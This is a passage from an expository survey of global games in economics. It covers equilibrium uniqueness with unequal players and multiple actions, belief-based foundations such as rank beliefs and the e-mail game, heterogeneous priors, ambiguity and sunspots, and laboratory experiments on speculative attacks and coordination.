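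With small traders only, the threshold is 1 − c for any distribution of the errors. Here, everyone knows θ almost perfectly in both columns, and each column has a unique equilibrium, but the two equilibria differ. An observer would have to know whose errors are smaller to predict when the peg falls.

### Unequal players and more actions

The outcome can be independent of the errors even when players differ. In lecture slides from 2024, Oyama argues this for two players with two actions and different payoffs. Suppose that each wants to invest if the other is sufficiently likely to invest, and that the required probability falls as θ rises. With a flat prior, both players' beliefs about the gap between their signals come from the same distribution. As a result, the probabilities that each player, at their own cutoff, assigns to the other's signal being above the other's cutoff add up to 1.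 For example, if the first player thinks this is 60% likely, the second thinks it is 40% likely.

In the earlier investment game, a player invests only if he thinks the other will invest with probability at least 1 − θ. If the second player receives an extra 0.2 whenever he invests, he needs a probability of only 0.8 − θ. As the signal errors vanish, both cutoffs approach θ = 0.4, where the two required probabilities, 60% for the first player and 40% for the second, add up to 1. The shape of the error distribution affects the gap between the cutoffs but not the state they approach.

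Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove limit uniqueness in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* for any finite number of players and of ordered actions, such as how much to invest. Their theorem requires dominance regions at both ends, strategic complementarity, payoffs that vary continuously with the state, and a gain from higher actions that rises with the state at some minimum rate or faster. Limit uniqueness then holds except at a few signals where the action changes. The regime-change game, whose payoffs jump, does not meet the last two conditions, so it needs a separate proof.

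Their argument generalizes the derivative test. They assume a flat prior and suppose that the largest and smallest strategies that survive deletion differ. They then shift the smallest strategy towards lower signals by a distance Δ, so that it prescribes higher actions at each signal. They choose Δ so that the shifted strategy lies at or above the largest strategy everywhere and just touches it at some signal x.

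A player with signal x who faces the shifted strategy expects the same actions from the others as a player with signal x + Δ who faces the original one. She differs only in expecting a lower state, so she should choose a lower action than that player. The others' actions are no higher under the largest strategy than under the shifted one, so complementarity gives her no reason to choose a higher action. But the two strategies touch at x, so her action is not lower. This is possible only if Δ is zero, and the largest and smallest strategies must therefore be the same. With any other continuous prior, the argument holds in the limit.

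The outcome that survives can still depend on the distribution of the errors. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner give an example with two identical players with four actions each. Oyama's slides reproduce a table by Christian Basteck, Tijmen Daniëls and Frank Heinemann (2013) that collects the known cases, including later ones. For two or three players, the table can be summarized as follows.

| Players | Two actions each | Three actions each | Four actions each |
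|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with the same payoffs | Same outcome for all errors | Same outcome for all errors | Can depend on the errors |
| Three, with the same payoffs | Same outcome for all errors | Can depend on the errors | Can depend on the errors |
| Two, with different payoffs | Same outcome for all errors | Can depend on the errors | Can depend on the errors |
| Three, with different payoffs | Can depend on the errors | Can depend on the errors | Can depend on the errors |

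With two identical players and two actions, there is only one cutoff, and the marginal player needs to know only how likely the other's signal is to be above hers. That probability is one half for any error distribution. With more actions there are several cutoffs, and she must also judge how likely the other's signal is to pass a cutoff some distance from her own signal. If the distance is three standard deviations of the error, the probability is about 1.7% with normal errors and 0.9% with uniform ones. Such differences persist in the limit because the cutoffs draw together as the errors shrink.

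Frankel, Morris and Pauzner also give conditions on payoffs under which the errors do not affect the selected outcome. As long as their assumptions hold, that outcome never depends on the prior or on payoffs at other states.

### When every payoff is uncertain

In all these models, one number, θ, determines the payoffs. Real players may be unsure about each entry in the payoff table separately, in which case a player's signal is a list of estimates. Veiel (2025) studied this case for two players with any number of actions and symmetric errors. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) reports Veiel's main theorem and builds on it.

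The theorem concerns better-response cycles. In such a cycle, the players take turns switching to an action that gives them a higher payoff, given the other's current action, and eventually return to the pair of actions they started from. Contagion from the dominance regions can follow this cycle without settling on one outcome.

As Golden states the criterion, limit uniqueness holds exactly when no set of actions closed under best replies contains a risk-dominant better-response cycle. The theorem applies to games with strategic complementarity and quasi-concave payoffs. Quasi-concavity in a player's own action normally means that her payoff does not fall and then rise again as she raises that action.

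Golden shows that there are no cycles if the payoff table has rank one, meaning that each payoff is the product of two numbers, one that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the other player's. In the investment game, for example, the first number is 1 if the player invests and 0 if she stays out, and the second is θ if her opponent invests and θ − 1 if he does not.

With complementarity and rank-one payoffs, the sign of the opponent's number determines whether a player gains by moving up or down. If both players gain by moving up, each move gives the other more reason to continue upwards, so neither ever comes back down. The same holds in reverse if both gain by moving down. If one gains by moving up and the other by moving down, each keeps moving in her own direction until both gain by moving the same way. The first player can therefore never return to her starting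 action in a cycle.

The result also holds under small errors in the payoffs. In the investment game at θ = 0.4, a player who switches her action changes her payoff by at least 0.4. Golden proves that if every payoff differs from its value in this game by less than half that amount, here 0.2, there are still no cycles, even if the new game lacks complementarity.

These results about cycles have complete proofs of their own. The step from the absence of cycles to limit uniqueness depends on Veiel's theorem, and therefore on quasi-concave payoffs. Golden then considers players who estimate the payoffs by comparing many similar markets. Limit uniqueness is only a conjecture in that case, because Veiel's theorem does not cover the errors in such estimates.

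A game of rank two can have a cycle. Golden gives an example with three actions for each player, full complementarity and a cycle of six steps, the shortest possible in such games. But the example does not show that limit uniqueness fails at rank two. When the second player chooses the middle action, the first player's payoffs from the three actions are about 0.50, 0.37 and 0.54. These payoffs fall and then rise, so they are not quasi-concave and Veiel's criterion does not apply.

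## How much does uniqueness depend on what players believe about each other?

In nearly all the models so far, players form their beliefs in the same way. Chance picks θ, each player sees it with a random error, and everyone knows the probabilities involved. Few real speculators get their information this way. Economists including Christopher Sims and Michael Woodford questioned whether anyone could sensibly compare the precision of public and private signals without knowing what those signals are in real life.

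Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, reply that critics take the noise in players' signals too literally. They see the noise as a convenient way to relax common knowledge and say other ways might work as well. They therefore leave signals out and ask which beliefs about θ and about one another lead players to a single outcome.

### From common knowledge to common p-belief

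A player p-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. Common p-belief, which came up in Hellwig's result on vanishing errors, requires that everyone p-believes the event, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on. When p is 1, this is practically the same as common knowledge.

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet found a way to verify an infinite list of statements without checking each one. They call an event p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it is true. Anyone who p-believes such an event must also p-believe that everyone else does, and repeating this step gives every later statement on the list.

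An attack can succeed without everyone, so Morris and Shin also keep track of how many players hold a belief. Suppose that a regime falls by itself if θ is 0 or less, stands whatever happens if θ is above 1, and in between falls if a share a of the players attack. Unlike in the usual regime-change game, a does not vary with θ. A player for whom attacking is not dominant can justify an attack only if she gives a probability of at least c to each of these statements:

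1. θ is at most 1.
2. At least a share a of the players give statement 1 a probability of at least c.
3. At least a share a of the players give statement 2 a probability of at least c, and so on.

If she doubts the first statement, she expects to lose by attacking even if everyone else attacks. If she doubts the second, she expects too few others to consider attacking. Each later statement corresponds to one more round of deletion, and a player who accepts them all can justify attacking.

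Let a be 0.6 and c be 0.3, with a flat prior and uniform errors of at most 0.1. When θ is 1, 60% of the players have signals at or below 1.02. A player with a signal of 1.02 thinks θ lies between 0.92 and 1.12, so she gives θ ≤ 1 a probability of 40%. At lower values of θ, even more players are at least this confident. So whenever θ is at most 1, at least 60% of the players give θ ≤ 1 a probability of at least 40%. Because 40% is more than the 30% they need, the whole list holds.

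Refraining fails the corresponding check. The regime stands if more than 40% of the players refrain, and a player refrains only if she is at least 70% sure that it will stand. Suppose players refrain when they are confident that θ is above some level k between 0 and 1. When θ is just above k, the 40% with the highest signals include some who are only 60% sure that θ is above k. These players prefer to attack, whatever k is, so every player without a dominant action attacks.

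In general, players attack if a + c is below 1 and refrain if it is above 1. Errors of 0.01 would give the same percentages as errors of 0.1. The derivative test gives the same answer because the marginal player's payoff, 1 − a − c, is 0.1 in this example at every cutoff in the middle range, so it is never zero.

### Players who think they are typical

The percentages stay the same because the players have uniform rank beliefs, which earlier sections derived from a flat prior. In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) start from rank beliefs instead. They show that players have a unique rationalizable action (one that survives deletion) whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. Their result does not require the noise to go to zero. Morris and Yildiz explain in *Crises* that vanishing noise produces uniqueness because it makes rank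 beliefs uniform, so it is one way to meet the condition.

Their proof covers finitely many players, because they had no model of beliefs about beliefs for a continuum of players. Balbus and colleagues supply one. They do not assume a common prior, so players may disagree about θ for reasons other than their signals. Their solution concept, interim correlated rationalizability, keeps an action only if it is a best reply to some belief about θ and the others' remaining actions. That belief must be consistent with what the player thinks about θ and the others' beliefs, but it may include any correlation between θ and the others' actions.

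The uniqueness proof uses the investment game, where investing pays θ minus the share of players who don't invest. Suppose each member of a group of players expects between 45% and 55% of the population to be no more optimistic about θ than she is, and at least 95% of the population to belong to the group.

Take the most optimistic member who could still justify staying out, and suppose she expects θ to be x. She can justify staying out only if she thinks a share of at least x might stay out too. The other members who might stay out are no more optimistic than she is, so she expects them to make up at most 55% of the population. Players outside the group add at most 5%, so x is at most 0.6. Every member who expects θ to be above 0.6 must therefore invest, and by the same reasoning, every member who expects it to be below 0.4 must stay out. Between 0.4 and 0.6, both actions may survive. This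 range shrinks towards 0.5 as the two tolerances, here 5 percentage points each, go to zero.

Morris and Shin show that uniqueness holds if all players without a dominant action have the same rank beliefs, even if those beliefs are not uniform, though the threshold then depends on them. Uniqueness also survives if players with higher signals expect to rank lower. For example, a student with a high mark may conclude that the test was easy and that most of the class did even better. Players reason like this when the prior is U-shaped, with extreme values of θ more likely than moderate ones.

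With a normal prior, by contrast, players with higher signals expect to rank higher. There is still only one outcome if rank beliefs change slowly enough compared with estimates of θ. In the investment game with public information, the share of others that the marginal player expects to have lower signals must rise by less than her estimate does. This is the derivative test for that game, so the limit on public precision is in effect a limit on how fast rank beliefs can change.

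Morris and Shin's second condition allows players to differ, but requires each player's beliefs about the gap between her signal and the others' not to depend on her signal. In their example, two players can invest in a project that, in the middle range of θ, succeeds only if both do. Success pays 1, and each player privately knows whether her own cost is high or low. Both invest in almost all of the middle range if their average costs add up to less than 1. Suppose the cost is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the high cost has a probability of 25% for one player and 50% for the other. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, so both players invest there, even when their own cost is 0.7.

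### Could a different small change select the other outcome?

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) argue in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability* that a unique prediction may reflect the modeller's choice of uncertainty more than the situation itself. They illustrate this with two versions of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, in which two players play the investment game.

In the first version, θ is equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4. The first player sees its value. If it is 0.4, her computer sends the other player a message, his computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

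If θ is −0.4, the first player stays out. A second player who has received nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4, so he stays out as well. A first player who has sent one message and had no reply thinks there is a two-thirds chance that her message was lost, in which case the second player stays out. Investing would earn her at most 0.4 − 2/3, or about −0.27, so she stays out too. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, so both players stay out however many they have exchanged.

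In the second version, the alternative to 0.4 is 1.2 instead of −0.4. The first player invests if θ is 1.2, and a second player who receives no message invests too. At each later step, a player believes the other will invest with probability at least two thirds. The expected payoff from investing is therefore at least 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07, so both players invest.

After a hundred messages in either version, each player knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels. If θ = 0.4 were common knowledge, investing and staying out would both be equilibria. Both versions depart only slightly from common knowledge, but the only equilibrium is staying out in one and investing in the other.

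Weinstein and Yildiz prove a general result for games with finitely many players and actions, where every action is strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. If a player could rationally choose an action in a model with finitely many possible beliefs, then for any k, a slight change to her first k levels of beliefs, with whatever change is necessary at higher levels, can make that action her only rationalizable one. It remains her only rationalizable action after any sufficiently small further change to her beliefs.

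The construction of these beliefs starts at the lowest level, with a player whose action is the best reply to some guess about what the others will do. It replaces that guess with a belief that the others have payoffs that make the guessed actions dominant. The player then has a firm reason to expect those actions, so only her best reply survives. Each repetition of this step moves the players with unusual payoffs to a higher level of belief, such as what one player believes another believes.

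The theorem implies that almost any game with several rationalizable outcomes is very close to games with only one, but that outcome differs among the nearby games. An economist who can observe only finitely many levels of belief can therefore never be sure which outcome would remain in a more complete model. A prediction is robust to this uncertainty only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy.

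Global games with normal errors can also select either outcome. Weinstein and Yildiz take an example from Morris and Shin in which both public and private errors in the investment game vanish while α²/β stays at 2π. If the public mean y is 0.6, the limiting cutoff is about 0.29, and players with signals near 0.4 invest. If y is 0.4, the cutoff is about 0.71, and players with those signals don't invest. In both cases, they are almost certain that θ is close to 0.4.

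### Are the beliefs in global games more natural?

Morris and Shin respond to this challenge by arguing that the global-game perturbation is natural or reasonable because a player's beliefs about players with similar information do not change abruptly as her own information changes. In the simplest case, every player thinks she is typical. This is plausible when many people separately estimate the same thing and none has reason to think her estimate is unusually high or low.

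The two e-mail games do not fit this description. After the first few messages, both players have the same estimate of θ, so they can rank themselves only by the number of messages, not by optimism. Each player always thinks she has a two-thirds chance of being ahead.

This reply explains why the two results are compatible. The uniqueness theorem requires rank beliefs to be approximately common certainty at every level, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz change beliefs freely above level k. The reply also gives economists something more concrete to look for than the precision of signals. But it does not show that actual traders hold the beliefs the theorem requires, and data on finitely many levels of belief could never rule out the alternatives.

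Much depends on what counts as a small change. Weinstein and Yildiz compare what players believe once they have their information. Others, including Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris in 1997, compare the probabilities before players receive any information. By that second measure, both e-mail games are far from common knowledge of θ = 0.4, because θ equals 0.4 only half the time. In Kajii and Morris's framework, a nearby model can select staying out when θ is 0.4, but none can select investing.

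Weinstein and Yildiz accept that the second approach is important when there is an actual earlier stage that economists know something about. For example, if speculators all receive estimates from forecasters with known track records, an economist has some basis for choosing a distribution of errors. But Weinstein and Yildiz think the earlier stage is often just a modelling device, and then the choice of distribution needs some other defence.

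Standard global games leave out private signals about what other players have observed. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015), players receive such signals, and there are several equilibria when the signals are precise enough, even though nobody has any public information. More precise private signals therefore favour uniqueness only if they are about θ and reveal little about what others have seen.

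### When players openly disagree

In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, Wolfgang Kuhle gives players different priors about θ. Each prior still has precision α, but its mean varies across players, following a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ_μ. Everyone knows this distribution, much as traders can read one another's published exchange-rate forecasts.

A player attacks if her estimate of θ, which combines her prior mean with her signal, is low enough. The indifference condition for the marginal estimate is the same as before, but estimates are more spread out because they now reflect differences in priors as well as errors. Combining it with the critical-mass condition gives

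Φ([α(θ* − y) − √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c)] / √(β + α²σ_μ²)) = θ*.

The left side rises with θ*, with a slope of at most α/√(2π(β + α²σ_μ²)). If this is no more than 1, the two sides can be equal only once. There is then one threshold for every y and c, and the condition can be written as

√(β/α² + σ_μ²) ≥ 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

If σ_μ is zero, this becomes √β/α ≥ 1/√(2π), which is equivalent to the standard test α/√β ≤ √(2π). As σ_μ grows, the condition becomes easier to meet. The table shows the effect in the earlier example with three thresholds, where α = 5, β = 1, c = 0.5 and y = 0.5.

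| Standard deviation of prior means, σ_μ | Regime thresholds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993 |
| 0.2 | 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.21, 0.5 and 0.79 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 |

Kuhle explains that disagreement leaves fewer players with moderate views, who might attack or refrain depending on what they expect others to do. When there are few such players, a change in expectations changes too few players' decisions to sustain a second equilibrium.

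If σ_μ is above 0.40, there is a single threshold for any α and β, even if nobody has private information. This is a lot of disagreement, since with y at 0.5, about a fifth of the players' best initial guess would be that the regime was either doomed or invulnerable. The result also requires players to treat their disagreement as purely a difference of opinion. If they thought others' views contained information about θ, they would revise their own, and the disagreement would shrink.

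### When players do not know how good their signals are

In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, Ui (2024) studies players who know only that the precision of their signals lies in some range. Each player chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff over that range is highest.

Suppose a project pays 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. It succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two thirds of the players invest. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Each player's signal is correct with a probability between 50% and 100%.

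- A player with a bad signal fears that it is perfectly accurate, in which case the project is sure to fail. She stays out.
- A player with a good signal fears that signals are worthless. In that case, half of the others have bad signals and stay out, so too few invest. She stays out too.

The only outcome is that nobody invests. If everyone knew that the signals were worthless, there would be two equilibria, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does.

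These worst cases favour staying out, the safe action, because it pays the same whatever happens. In the investment game with normal signals, Ui shows that the highest equilibrium cutoff under ambiguity equals the highest cutoff that any single precision in the range would give. At a lower cutoff, investing would lose the marginal player money under some precision in the range. With α = 2, players invest if their signals are above the following cutoffs.

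| What players know about the precision β | Cutoff if y = 0.55 | Cutoff if y = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| It is 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| It is 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| It is 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| It is between 1 and 4 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Suppose players initially know that β is 2. If y is 0.55, learning that their signals are worse than that makes them invest more readily, because they rely more on the favourable public information, but becoming unsure how good their signals are makes them more cautious. If y is 0.45, both changes make them more cautious.

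Ambiguity can also restore uniqueness. When y is below 0.5, signals of a known low precision can lead to several equilibria, but only one remains if players are sufficiently unsure about the precision.

News of uncertain quality can make a crisis more or less likely, depending on which action is safe. It makes a currency attack less likely, because speculators are safe if they leave the currency alone. But it makes a debt crisis more likely, because creditors are safe if they refuse to renew a loan. Both results assume that players are extremely cautious and consider only the worst case.

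### Signals that have nothing to do with payoffs

Heinemann and Illing showed by iterated deletion of dominated strategies that public sunspots cannot move a unique threshold. A sunspot gives players something to coordinate on, but it contains no information about θ or the other players' signals. Heinemann and Illing attribute uniqueness to uncertainty about what others know, and a sunspot does not remove that uncertainty.

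With several equilibria, sunspots can matter a great deal. In the example with thresholds of 0.007 and 0.993, a sunspot that switched players between the lowest and highest cutoffs would determine the outcome for almost every vulnerable regime. Regimes outside the range between those thresholds would fall or survive regardless of the sunspot.

In these models, everyone sees the same sunspot. *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack* (Mitkov 2025) studies a game in which each player sees it with a small error of her own. The sunspot is the only source of uncertainty, and a defender of the regime chooses an action that affects the payoff from attacking. Standard global-game results do not apply because the defender chooses the fundamental, which in a global game is random.

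Small errors in observing a sunspot make it hard for the sunspot to influence behaviour. Suppose that everyone knows the regime falls if 60% attack, that attacking costs 0.3, and that players plan to attack if the sunspot they see is below some level. A player who sees exactly that level, and who has a uniform rank belief, thinks the attack has a 40% chance of succeeding. She strictly prefers to attack, and so do players who see slightly higher sunspots, so the plan is not an equilibrium wherever the level is set. It could be an equilibrium only if the critical mass and the cost added up to exactly 1.

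A defender can change this by changing the payoffs. The sunspot matters only if the defender's action leaves the player at the cutoff indifferent, and the defender's incentive to choose that action depends on how likely an attack is. Mitkov finds that an attack is equally likely in every equilibrium where sunspots influence behaviour, and uses this to calculate the probability of a bank run caused by a sunspot. The result does not rule out equilibria in which players ignore the sunspot.

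## Do people in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

Field data rarely show what each speculator or depositor knew, so the most direct tests of global games are laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter controls the signals. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) applies a global game to data on coups d'état, but its estimates rely on the equilibrium being unique, so they do not test whether it is.

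With private signals, the theory predicts that each player follows a threshold strategy, that everyone uses the same cutoff, and that a player whose signal is exactly at this cutoff is indifferent. Experiments support the first prediction well. People's cutoffs are only roughly the same, and are often some way from the predicted value. When the precision of the signals changes, cutoffs also tend to move in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

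### An attack by fifteen students

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports the first laboratory test of Morris and Shin's 1998 model. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the sessions in detail. Students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15, and each chose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option stood for attacking, but the instructions never mentioned attacks or speculation.

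The safe option paid 20 in one half of each session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y stood for a weaker currency, so it raised the reward for a successful attack and lowered the number of attackers needed. In most sessions the number needed was (80 − Y)/4, which is ten when Y is 40 and five when Y is 60. Since high values of Y favour attacking, a lower cutoff means that people are more willing to attack.

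In 13 sessions everyone learned Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal drawn uniformly from within 10 of Y. Each session had 16 rounds, and in each round the students made ten decisions before they saw any results.

When the safe option pays 20 and Y is common knowledge, both outcomes are equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76. With private signals, the only equilibrium cutoff is 41.8.

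### Nearly everyone uses a threshold

Heinemann and colleagues counted a student as using a threshold in a given round if every number at which she attacked was higher than every number at which she did not, and she made no dominated choices. Among students new to the experiment, 92% met this standard on average. About 11 out of 15 did so in the first round, and at least 13 in the last four rounds. Later experiments, described below, used slightly different standards and found similar shares, with 93% in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (Szkup and Trevino, 2020) and about 90% in *Information quality and regime change* (Helland, Iachan and colleagues, 2021).

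This is weak evidence for a unique equilibrium. The earlier example in which the derivative test fails has three equilibria, and players follow threshold strategies in all of them. Seeing only that players attack on one side of a cutoff is therefore not enough to distinguish that game from one with a single equilibrium.

The sessions with common information confirm this. With common information, the theory allows many equilibria, including some without a single cutoff, such as attacking at 40 but not at 50. Yet the students used thresholds about as often as with private signals. Heinemann and colleagues explain that a threshold is the best reply to people who choose at random as well as to people who use thresholds, because attacking pays more and needs fewer attackers to succeed when Y is higher. A student can therefore use a threshold without any of the reasoning behind the uniqueness proof.

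### Do people settle on the same outcome?

Cutoffs differed among members of the same group. In most versions of the game with private signals, the estimated standard deviation of individual cutoffs within a group was about 10, even in the last four rounds. With common information, the estimate was about 8.

If common information allowed self-fulfilling attacks, different groups might settle on different cutoffs, or a group might switch from one to another. Heinemann and colleagues found little sign of either. Each session had two halves. In 24 of the 26 halves with common information, a single level of Y separated all failed attacks from all successful ones. With private signals, this happened in only 9 of 24 halves, largely because random errors could determine whether an attack succeeded.

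The groups also behaved similarly to one another. With a safe payoff of 20 and the usual number of attackers needed, attacks began to succeed at levels of Y between about 33 and 48 in the nine inexperienced groups with common information, and between about 38 and 50 in the ten groups with private signals. Multiple equilibria therefore did not make attacks noticeably less predictable. There could still have been several equilibria, since people with similar habits may all choose the same one.

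Earlier experience also affected the cutoffs people used. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had first played with a payoff of 50 used cutoffs about 5 units lower than groups that started at 20. In the theory, the cutoff for a given safe payoff does not depend on which payoff people played first.

In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) tested convergence in a game that takes only four rounds of deletion to solve. Two players choose between a safe action that pays X and a risky one that pays 80 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. X is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, with equal probability. Each player sees one of five private signals, each compatible with only two or three neighbouring values of X.

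At the two highest signals, the safe action is worth more than 80 on average, so players can rule out the risky one. A player with the middle signal then knows there is a one-third chance that her opponent has one of those two signals and plays safe. The risky action is therefore worth at most 53 to her on average, while the safe one is worth 70. In two more rounds of this reasoning, players rule out the risky action at the two lowest signals. Both players should therefore always play safe, even when X is 50 and each could earn 80 by both playing risky.

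The four groups that played this game with private signals moved close to the prediction over 50 rounds with changing opponents. In the last rounds, players with the lowest signal chose the risky action only 12% of the time. The groups took about 30 rounds to converge, and earlier trials that stopped after 15 rounds had not converged. When players knew X, the risky action remained significantly more common.

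Cabrales and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that choosing the worse action cost only 40% as much, while the predicted outcome stayed the same. Four of the eight groups with private signals converged to that outcome. In two others, players with the lowest signal ended up always choosing the risky action, and in the remaining two they chose it about 60% and 66% of the time. So groups playing the same game, which has a unique equilibrium, reached opposite outcomes within 50 rounds.

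The players' comments gave no sign that they deleted dominated strategies. They seem to have abandoned the risky action after it earned them nothing. Milgrom and Roberts proved that many kinds of learning eventually lead to a unique equilibrium, but not how long this takes. When mistakes cost less, people have less reason to correct them.

### How close are the cutoffs to the predicted ones?

The next table gives the average cutoffs of inexperienced students in the last four rounds of each half-session run by Heinemann and colleagues. In the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is the best one for all the players, everyone attacks whenever Y is above the safe payoff.

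| Safe payoff | Attackers needed if Y is 40 | Payoff-dominant cutoff | Predicted cutoff with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed with common information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 6 | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals, the predicted cutoff is accurate when the safe payoff is 20, but 6 to 9 units too high when the safe payoff is 50. With common information, the observed cutoffs lie between the global-game prediction and the payoff-dominant one. The rows with six attackers come from only two sessions for each kind of information.

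The theory does better at predicting the direction of changes. With private signals, cutoffs rose when the safe option paid more and when success required more attackers, as the theory predicts. If subjects had played the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the number of attackers needed would not have affected their cutoffs.

With common information, attacks began to succeed at a level of Y about 2.5 units lower, which raises the probability of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that a central bank that always publishes its information may face more attacks, but that the attacks would not be less predictable.

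### More precise signals make people bolder

Szkup and Trevino paired 144 students in New York for 50 rounds of an investment game. The risky action costs 18. If θ is between 0 and 100, the action pays θ when both players choose it and nothing otherwise. If θ is 100 or more, the action pays θ whatever the partner does. The players know that θ is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50. Each pair received signals of a given precision. The efficient cutoff is 18, and the predicted cutoff approaches 36 as the signal errors shrink to zero.

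A mean of 50 is favorable when the cost is only 18, so the theory predicts that players with imprecise signals will rely on the mean, expect their partners to do the same, and choose the risky action readily. It predicts that they will become more cautious as their signals become more precise. Players in the experiment became bolder instead, and a second experiment with 58 students, who also reported their beliefs, showed this reversal even more clearly.

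In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let another 104 students choose how precise a signal to buy. A signal with a standard deviation of 1 cost 6, and one with a standard deviation of 20 cost 1. In equilibrium, both partners buy a signal with a standard deviation of 10, which was also the most popular choice. The last column of the table covers students who chose an action after seeing their signals, in pairs whose members settled on similar precisions. Its three rows group standard deviations of 1 with 3, 6 with 10, and 16 with 20.

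| Standard deviation of the errors | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed when subjects also reported beliefs | Observed when subjects bought their signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 | – | – |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 | 58.5 |

In the first experiment, the difference between 40.2 and 35.8 is not statistically significant, but both cutoffs are significantly higher than 27.6. Cutoffs also varied widely between individuals. Even in the last 25 rounds, the standard deviation was about 19 or more at each level of precision with noisy signals.

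The last column reflects both the effect of precision and differences between the people who bought each signal. Szkup and Trevino suggest that people who were already inclined to take the risky action paid for more precise signals. Everyone who preferred one of the three most precise signals used a threshold, while 22% of those who preferred the cheapest always took the safe action. Such self-selection can't explain the reversal in the first experiment, where the experimenters assigned the precision.

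Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient cutoffs when they gave subjects precise signals and a new partner in every round, so subjects do not seem to need repeated play with the same partner to cooperate.

The same reversal appears in larger groups. Helland and colleagues had 160 students in Norway play a regime-change game in groups of ten, with payoffs like those of Heinemann and colleagues and a safe payoff of 20. The largest possible error was 10 in half the groups and 20 in the others. The predicted cutoff falls from 41.4 to 37.8 when the errors are larger, for the reason Heinemann and Illing gave for games in which the reward varies with the state. But the students with larger errors used significantly higher cutoffs.

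In both games, theory predicts that people will take the risky action less often when their private signals are precise than when they are noisy, but for different reasons. Szkup and Trevino's prediction depends on favourable public information, and Helland and colleagues' on the shape of the rewards. Since the subjects did the opposite in both games, the cause is probably not specific to one of them. The results also weaken Heinemann and Illing's case for giving speculators more precise private information, because in these experiments such information would have encouraged attacks.

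### Limited reasoning or optimism about others?

Iterated deletion can require hundreds of steps, but Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people reasoned about one another for no more than about three levels. Level-k models include such a limit. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and players at higher levels respond in the same way to those below them.

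Kneeland's *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (2016) shows that such models predict threshold strategies with both private and public information, as well as the observed differences between the two. According to Helland and colleagues, her model fits the 2004 data better than equilibrium does.

The 2004 data also suggest that people's beliefs about the size of an attack differ from those of the marginal player in the theory. Suppose that the safe payoff is 20 and Y is 44, so that nine attackers are enough. A player with a uniform rank belief thinks the number of others who attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14. She needs at least eight of them, so the probability of success is 7/15 and her expected payoff from attacking is about 20.5. If Y is just below 44, an attack needs ten players and her expected payoff falls below 20, so her cutoff is 44 when Y is common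 information.

Heinemann and colleagues found that the common-information sessions were fitted better by assuming each player believes that the others each attack independently with a probability of two thirds. Under this belief, the number of others attacking is usually close to nine, and the cutoff falls to 40. The resulting prediction is within 2 units of the point at which attacks begin to succeed in 64% of cases, compared with 18% for the uniform belief. But Heinemann and colleagues chose two thirds after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that this was not a fair test.

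Helland and colleagues use a level-k model to explain the effect of noise. If lower-level players attack more readily than higher-level players, larger errors make the lower-level players' attacks less well coordinated. Higher-level players then expect less help from them and become more cautious. Helland and colleagues can account for the difference between their two treatments without changing the level-0 rule or the share of players at each level. To match the cutoffs themselves, they also have to assume that players dislike risk, although risk aversion alone would not reverse the effect of noise.

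The same kind of model does not explain Szkup and Trevino's results unless level-0 players also react to the precision of the signals, which would make them partly strategic. Risk aversion does not explain the results either, because subjects would have to dislike risk when their signals were imprecise and seek it when their signals were precise.

Szkup and Trevino propose instead that people are too optimistic about others when signals are precise and too pessimistic when signals are imprecise. In their second experiment, they paid subjects for accurate reports of their beliefs about θ and their partner's choice. The subjects' estimates of θ were close to the best possible ones, though they trusted the noisiest signals somewhat too much. As proposed, subjects with precise signals generally thought their partner was more likely to choose the risky action than the theory implies, and those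 with the least precise signals thought it less likely.

This optimism must be very strong near the cutoff. At a signal of 19.2, with an error of about 1, the risky action is worthwhile only if the partner is about 94% likely to choose it too. If both players use 19.2 as their cutoff, the true probability is close to 50%.

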